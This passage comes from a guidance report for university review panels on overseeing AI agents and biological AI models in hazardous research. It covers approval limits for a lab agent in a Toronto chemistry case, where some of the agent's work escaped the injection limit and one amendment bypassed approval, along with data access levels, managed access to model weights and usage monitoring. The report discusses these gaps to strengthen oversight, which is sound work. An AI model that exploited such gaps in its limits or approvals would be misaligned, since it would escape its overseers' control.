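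King warns that human review "may become perfunctory", and that a nominal approver can create an illusion of accountability. Approvers need enough information, time, authority and competence to say no. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were greatest in decision-making. Although the experiments did not study hazard reviews, they give a university reason to test whether its approvers catch mistakes.

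The problem gets worse as the number of requests grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent submits 300 requests a week and a scientist has five hours to review them, which allows one minute each. If the scientist reviews only the 10 that involve a new organism, chemical or piece of equipment, each gets half an hour. The rule for choosing those 10 is then a safeguard too, so people should write it and the agent should not be able to change it.

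Tomašev and colleagues expect ethics and animal-care committees to receive many more proposals as AI systems generate research plans. They suggest that AI could check routine, low-risk studies and send difficult ones to people. That would save time, but the AI could mistake a dangerous study for a routine one, and then no person would review it. A committee that tries this should have people check a sample of the studies the AI clears.

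*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* proposes matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and expanding that freedom only after the agent has a documented record of reliability. An agent might choose the order of harmless measurements from the first day but need approval for every new synthesis until the university has a year of results.

### A documented case in Toronto

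*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how people supervised an agent in a real chemistry laboratory. The team wanted to find the best oxidant for making an organic dye. People prepared 28 small samples on a plate. The agent chose the order in which an instrument measured them, interpreted the results and decided which samples to measure again.

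A researcher approved the campaign's limits once and separately switched on the agent's ability to act. The limits covered the aim, the method, the samples and the number of injections (an injection is one measurement of one sample). The agent then needed no approval for individual measurements. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

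Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests. In one case, the agent tried to use the instrument before the researcher had enabled it. The other 11 involved repeated requests, a full queue or conflicts over the instrument. These refusals are good evidence that the controls worked in ordinary use, but none tested whether the system could recognise a dangerous experiment.

The records also show two weaknesses in the limits. About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval process. The campaign used only 20 injections, but another 12 did not count towards the limit, including 11 that the agent submitted before the campaign was approved. A committee should ask whether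 a limit covers all of an agent's work or only the part labelled a campaign.

Nobody tested the emergency stop during the physical work. Liu and colleagues also say that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. That limitation mattered less here because people had prepared the samples and the agent could not start new reactions. The team wants the system to choose what to prepare as well, which would need a chemical hazard review.

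Tight limits did not seem to prevent useful work. The team later replayed the recorded data to the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, with different injection limits. The agent found the best sample in every trial that allowed at least eight injections. With a limit of 28, it worked through the plate in order and did not measure the best sample until its 21st injection. Only one trial used that limit, and all the trials used the same plate, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

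Someone should also check what a system has made. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes an earlier autonomous materials laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds, but later analysis found that many were versions of known materials. The mistake happened because people accepted the automated analysis without independent verification, not because the robots failed. A similar mistake with a toxic product could lead staff to use the wrong precautions.

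*ABC-Bench* showed that a robot can assemble DNA from a language model's scripts, but no public account of AI-directed biology appears to describe its oversight as fully as Liu and colleagues do. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes automatically blocking unsafe actions and keeping timestamped records that link each command to its physical result, but its developers have not finished the hardware and safety tests.

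### Additions to committee forms

Existing forms cover people because people have been the main users of laboratories. WHO guidance on laboratory biosecurity, for example, lists staff reliability, screening, recruitment, competence and training among its control measures. An AI agent has no training certificate, and a certificate for the person who started it does not show that the agent will follow the protocol. The question about AI use proposed in the African survey would identify many projects that use agents, but reviewers need more detail than a yes-or-no answer provides.

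*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a written "governance contract" for each system. The contract would cover the verified identity of the molecules, the tools and resources the agent may use, the points that need approval, the conditions for stopping and a full record of the work. A university could include most of this with five additions to its forms.

| Addition | What every applicant should state | Example |
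|---|---|---|
| AI tools used | Each model and version, the software and equipment connected to it, and the steps it affects | Biosafety: who will compare the finished organism with the design |
| Degree of autonomy | Which steps the agent only suggests, which it takes after approval and which it takes alone within limits | Chemical: which reagents it may combine and in what amounts |
| Limits on purchasing | What it may order, from whom and in what quantity, and who approves anything else | Radiation: the agent may not order sources, and the safety office places every order |
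| Conditions for stopping | What halts the work, who may restart it and when someone last tested the stop | Chemical: a temperature limit on a sensor that the agent cannot override |
| Who is accountable | Who authorises, monitors and suspends the work, and who investigates and reports incidents | Biosafety: the person at a remote laboratory who reports exposures |

The applicant should also say what login the agent uses. If it has a professor's permanent password, it can probably do anything the professor can, and the records may not show which of them acted. A separate login that expires after each task would limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen login.

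A radiation safety committee must already evaluate each user's training and experience, so the form should name a qualified person as the user and list the AI agent as equipment under that person's control. For chemistry, the university should also add AI-directed synthesis to the work that needs prior approval under its Chemical Hygiene Plan, because otherwise a form may never reach a reviewer.

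For all three hazards, the committee should ask for a demonstration before the first hazardous run. Staff can load water or another harmless material, let the agent begin, and press the stop button. They should then have the agent request something outside its limits, and confirm that the equipment does nothing until a person approves the request.

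## Setting conditions on data, access and publication

A panel with doubts about a project rarely has to refuse it. In the invented cases so far, most of the danger came from one dataset, one set of weights or one list of results, and the panel could restrict that part and approve the rest. But the condition has to address the actual risk. Restricting access to a model's weights achieves little if the paper explains how to rebuild the model cheaply.

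| Condition | Risk it reduces | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Leave data out of training | The model learns something dangerous | Someone with the weights trains the model on the missing data |
| Secure the model | Theft or a leak | A person with authorised access copies it |
| Managed access, which limits use to identified people on stated terms | Misuse by strangers | An approved user misuses the model or passes it on |
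| Delay or shorten publication | Others copy a hazardous method before safeguards are ready | Another group publishes the same method |
| Monitor use | Misuse by approved users | The misuse looks like ordinary research |
| Require the team to return for review | The project changes after approval | The team does not report the change |

### Restricting data by level

Developers who leave out dangerous data have mostly had to guess which data those are. Euronews (2026) quotes Pannu as saying that these developers had no expert-backed guidance. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which Pannu helped to write, offers a first version of such guidance. It defines the Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from the data. Hanke and colleagues would use these levels to trigger a review.

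| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
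| 3 | How viruses from families that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains | Users screened in advance |

These levels are unrelated to laboratory containment levels, despite their similar names. Genetic sequences alone mostly belong at level 1. The higher levels cover data that link a genetic change to its effect, such as measurements of how well a variant binds to human cells.

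From level 1 upwards, the host would log who used the data, limit how much each person could download and look for unusual behaviour. At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which approved researchers send their code. They could export only results that someone had checked, and could not export the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patients' records, though not for training large AI models.

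Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply only to new data, whoever paid for them. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and appeals respond to experience with human genetic data, where NIH committees can take months to consider a request and scientists have little chance to appeal.

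Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate the total cost to research. They accept that trusted research environments are expensive, especially with enough computing power for AI, and want Congress to help pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can comply. Restrictions can also delay research. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist who wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from a study of children. The study's new rules for protecting genomic information applied to all its data, and his group lost access for two months because its servers did not comply. A university should separate the sensitive records from the rest of a pathogen database before restricting access.

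Delay could do the most damage in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, considers how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Someone would still have to decide quickly whether an outbreak qualified, and the exception might not cover data on related viruses that vaccine designers wanted for comparison.

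The scheme also treats measurements of a virus's behaviour as more dangerous than sequences, on the assumption that the effects of a genetic change are hard to predict from the sequence alone. That assumption may prove wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive. If such models keep improving, restrictions on the higher levels will protect less. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, regards it as an open question whether controls can be limited to human pathogens or must cover more biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal published in *Science*, calls for governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

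A university panel can use the levels without waiting for Congress. It can ask applicants to state the level of any data they will create, and decide before the experiment who will hold the results. *BioTIER* sorts biological topics for decisions about the text that language models learn from, which the levels do not cover. Under this scheme, developers would leave a narrow set of the most dangerous topics out of training and refuse general users' questions about them. Vetted scientists could use models that cover a wider set of dual-use topics.

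There is also a precedent for restricting a model because of its training data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) barred researchers from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from NIH's controlled collections, or the models' weights, and from keeping the models after a project closed. NIH described this as a temporary pause. The purpose was privacy, but a funder could write a similar condition for hazardous data.

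### Releasing weights or offering a service

A university that offers a model as a service keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send requests and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software do this automatically. The university can see and limit requests, fix faults, and shut down the service.

If the university publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can run the model in private, train it further and pass it on. Nobody can recall published weights, so a decision to publish them is permanent, whereas a panel can reconsider every year whether to offer the model as a service.

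*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows a developer who offers a model as a service to use lighter checks than one who hands over the full model. This applies at every risk level except the lowest.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a service |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
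| 2: low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At level 2, an institutional email address might be enough to show affiliation. At level 3, the developer would confirm the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for evidence that they work in science. At level 4, the developer would also check the project, using evidence such as grant documents or a conversation with a colleague who knows about it.

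Carter and Butchello's example for level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments. Even at this level, the framework could allow approved users to receive the full model. A licence would forbid them to share it, but if one careless or dishonest user leaked it, the release could not be undone. For such a model, a university panel should prefer another option in the framework, a protected system that lets approved users work with the weights but not download them.

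The panel also needs to know what else the team will release, because a skilled person with the code and training data can recreate a model if they can afford the computing. Withholding only the weights may protect a model that cost millions of dollars to train, but it does little to protect one that a student could retrain over a weekend.

People who use a model through a hosted service may be unable to adapt it to a new task, connect it to other software or examine how it works. Some services let users supply data for further training without seeing the weights, but the host must then check that data. A service can also widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or much programming skill.

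### How long built-in safeguards last

Some teams want to publish weights because they have built safeguards into the model, such as filters or marks that identify its output. Carter and Butchello point out that people with the full model can remove these safeguards, so they are weak protection after release. Chan and colleagues note that most of the protection has to come from outside the model because biological models generally can't refuse a request.

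Leaving data out of training is harder to undo than a filter, but the experiments with Evo 2 and ESM3 showed that it does not reliably remove an ability. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls on new data could help, because an open model is less worrying if people can't get the data they would need to retrain it. That argument does not apply to virus genomes already in public databases.

Safeguards last longer when a model runs on a hosted service than when it is released publicly, because users cannot change the model and the host can fix weaknesses as they are found. Some hazardous requests will still get through, so the host also needs to know who its users are. Before a model is released publicly, the panel should judge it as if its filters had been removed and give only partial credit for hazardous data left out of its training.

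### Asking institutions to vouch for scientists

Managed access requires someone to decide who is a legitimate user. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, borrow a method from banks, which must check customers' identities and look for suspicious transactions. They reason that nobody can reliably predict whether a new protein design is dangerous, so a host should pay more attention to the person who requests it. Their system has three tiers, all of which apply to every user:

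1. Institutions act as gatekeepers. A researcher applies through their employer, which confirms who they are and what they plan to do, and vouches for them. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists.
2. Software screens the model's outputs for similarity to known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match leads to a review by a person and need not end access.
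3. The host monitors each user's behaviour over time. A person, never software alone, decides whether to suspend someone.

The declared purpose connects the tiers. A researcher developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer can quickly clear them. The same sequences would need an explanation if the researcher had said they were studying mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy.

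Users who broke the rules would lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for such users could lose access for its whole staff. Hosts would share lists of the users they had excluded, so that those users could not move to another service.

Feldman and colleagues say hosts could start immediately, without a new law, because institutions already vet the people they employ. This is the strongest part of the proposal, since a university knows far more about its staff than a host does. But a university can know that someone is a competent virologist without knowing what they ask a model to do. Feldman and colleagues recognise that a dishonest insider could work slowly enough to avoid notice and that a government could set up a front institution. They report no trial of the system, so it is unclear how often institutions would refuse to vouch for someone.

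Access conditions are hardest to set for independent scientists. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside institutions to have unsupervised access to tools that could design pandemic agents. An institution could sponsor such a person, but it would have to supervise them and accept the consequences of any misuse. Many institutions would probably refuse to take that risk for a stranger. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a sign of possible danger, which seems unfair because the applicant may simply have no contacts at a university.

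Scientists at little-known institutions face a similar problem. A host may look for a biosafety committee or federally funded research, but a good laboratory in a poorer country may have neither. Carter and Butchello found that common measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria. One of their interviewees wanted a person to assess the evidence rather than an automated check.

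A university that hosts a model should offer independent scientists a second way to apply. They could supply past work, a written plan and two referees who know the field, then use the service with a low request limit until they build up a record. The university should answer by a fixed date, give reasons for a refusal and let someone else hear any appeal. Appeals matter even more if hosts share exclusion lists, since one mistake could shut a scientist out of every host that uses the list. Feldman and colleagues leave the details of appeals to each host.

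### How practitioners judge these measures

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), published in September by the US-based Engineering Biology Research Consortium, concludes that managed access was not the most appropriate control for the tools of the time. The report draws on informal interviews with ten people, so it is useful for the arguments it presents but doesn't show how widely they are held.

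Cost is the most practical objection. Academic groups build many of these tools, and most can't afford to run servers for outside users or maintain the software. They also aren't trained to judge which applicants to trust. Rivera adds that experts have not described the threats clearly enough for developers to know which tools need control.

Withholding code also makes it harder for other scientists to check the work. *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, without the code. Other researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to see it. The public service allowed ten submissions a day, too few for a proper test. The protesters also feared that others would waste effort rebuilding the model, as researchers had already done with its predecessor.

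Biosecurity experts and tool developers disagree about how much restriction is worth accepting. Some developers say a design is not a hazard until someone makes it. Rivera doubts this answer will remain sufficient, because better tools will need fewer laboratory tests to find a design that works. Rivera expects that some future tools may justify managed access.

Rivera is more favourable to controls on data, provided they cover only the most sensitive datasets. Rivera praises NIH's *All of Us* programme, which links people's genomes to their medical histories. Users get access after their institution signs an agreement and they complete training and pass an examination. They then describe each new project but do not have to apply again. Judd (2026) has since proposed a national managed-access framework for biological data, in a memo the consortium published in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*.

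Rivera and Carter and Butchello disagree about timing more than about method. Both want public or charitable funding for shared computers on which academics could host risky models. Until those computers exist, a panel that requires a group to run a service should help it find the money, because otherwise the condition amounts to a refusal for any group without a rich sponsor.

### Publishing part of the work

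A panel can ask a team to delay a paper, leave out some of its contents or share those contents only with approved readers. A delay suits a hazard that someone can fix, such as a weakness in a safeguard, and should end when they have fixed it. If the danger will last, the team needs a way to share the sensitive material with scientists who have a good reason to see it. With either restriction, the project can lose its fundamental-research exclusion from export controls.

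Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how Wittmann and colleagues restricted access to the data and code from their 2025 *Science* paper. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.

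Under the arrangement, IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. The endowment also gives Microsoft less influence than yearly payments would, because IBBIS does not have to keep asking for money.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Its account appeared with the paper, so it could not show how many people would apply or how fairly the committee would treat them. A university could copy the independent committee and the plan for lifting restrictions, but most research groups could not fund an endowment. A shared archive run by a journal or a group of universities would be more realistic.

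The team should settle any restriction with the journal before submitting the paper. Carter and Butchello report that most journals and many funders expect authors to share data and tools openly, and several of their interviewees had to negotiate exceptions.

### Watching how people use a model

Simple monitoring can be useful. A host can count each person's requests and ask for an explanation when the number jumps. It can also look for sudden large downloads, especially by someone about to leave their job. Bloomfield and colleagues note that such checks don't require anyone to read the research itself. But it is difficult to know what normal use looks like, and a host that doesn't know will mistake legitimate heavy use for theft.

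For their highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest much more intrusive methods, including facial recognition and software that learns how a person types. Few university projects would justify these. Carter and Butchello heard that some scientists already hesitate to identify themselves because they fear losing funding over their research interests. A host should therefore collect only what it will use, limit who can read the logs and say when it will delete them.

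### An invented approval letter

This invented letter continues the case of the university genome model, whose developers agreed to leave out viruses that infect people. A broad model that nobody has tested in a laboratory would be level 2 on Carter and Butchello's scale. The panel treats this one as level 3 because the group will test its phage designs, and testing could make the model more useful to someone planning harm.

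- Decision: approved with conditions from 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027.
- Permitted use: designing phages to treat resistant bacterial infections.
- Reason for the conditions: someone could retrain the model on data from harmful viruses.
- Authority to stop the work: the lead professor, the panel's chair or the computing security manager.
- Appeals: to the vice president for research, who will reply within 20 working days.

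| Condition | Person responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain no viruses that infect people | The group's data manager | 15 January 2027, before training: a panel member compares the files with the approved list |
| The weights stay on the university's server, and two people must approve any copy | Computing security manager | 1 March 2027: an outside tester tries to copy them from an ordinary account |
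| Outside users work through the service after an identity check | Access officer | 1 June 2027: the panel reads every refusal and ten approvals |
| Staff review unusual use each month | Research security officer | 1 June 2027: the panel makes a harmless request that should raise an alert |
| The paper gives the methods and overall results, but the team withholds the weights and training code | Lead professor | Before the team submits the paper or posts it online |
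| Partners sign these conditions before they receive any files | Head of the contracts office | 1 September 2027: the panel compares the signatures with the record of transfers |

The panel will reopen the review if:

- anyone plans to train the model on data from viruses that infect eukaryotes;
- a test reveals a dangerous ability that the application did not predict;
- a copy of the weights leaves the server without approval;
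- someone named in the letter leaves the university;
- another group releases a model that appears to be equally capable.

The lead professor must tell the chair within one working day of any of these events, and the affected work stops until the chair replies.

### How conditions fail

Many conditions fail because nobody checks them. Suppose a panel has 40 approved projects with six conditions each, and each condition takes half an hour a year to check. Checking them all would take 120 hours a year. If the only administrator has 30 hours for this, three-quarters of the conditions will go unchecked. The panel should write fewer conditions, and staff should first check those that protect against permanent mistakes. In the example letter, they should test the lock on the weights before they read old access decisions.

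Checks also tend to stop when a grant ends or the person who ran them leaves. Carter and Butchello warn that less wealthy institutions and those with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even simple registration going. The panel should ask at the start who will pay for the server in five years, and what will happen to the weights if nobody does. If there is no answer, the letter should set a date for deleting the weights.

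Collaborators can break a condition without knowing it exists. A partner at another university may put the files on a shared drive, or a student may take a copy to a new job. Carter and Butchello recommend that licences for models at levels 3 and 4 forbid further sharing, and suggest having recipients sign the licence instead of accepting it with a click on a website. They found no standard licences for biological tools, so each university may have to pay lawyers to draft its own. Even a good licence does little to stop a stranger from using a leaked copy. Letting partners use the model through a hosted service is safer than sending them the weights.

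An equivalent model may also appear elsewhere. Researchers openly rebuilt an earlier version of AlphaFold for good reasons, and a capable group could do the same with a model that a panel has restricted. The restriction would then still burden honest users but provide very little protection. Before accepting a claim in a press release that two models are equivalent, the panel should ask for the same tests on both, including tests of the ability that caused the concern.

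Suppose a laboratory abroad publishes a phage model six months after the invented letter. Tests show it matches the university's original model, but not a newer version the group improved with its own experimental results. The panel could release the original weights and keep the newer ones on the server.
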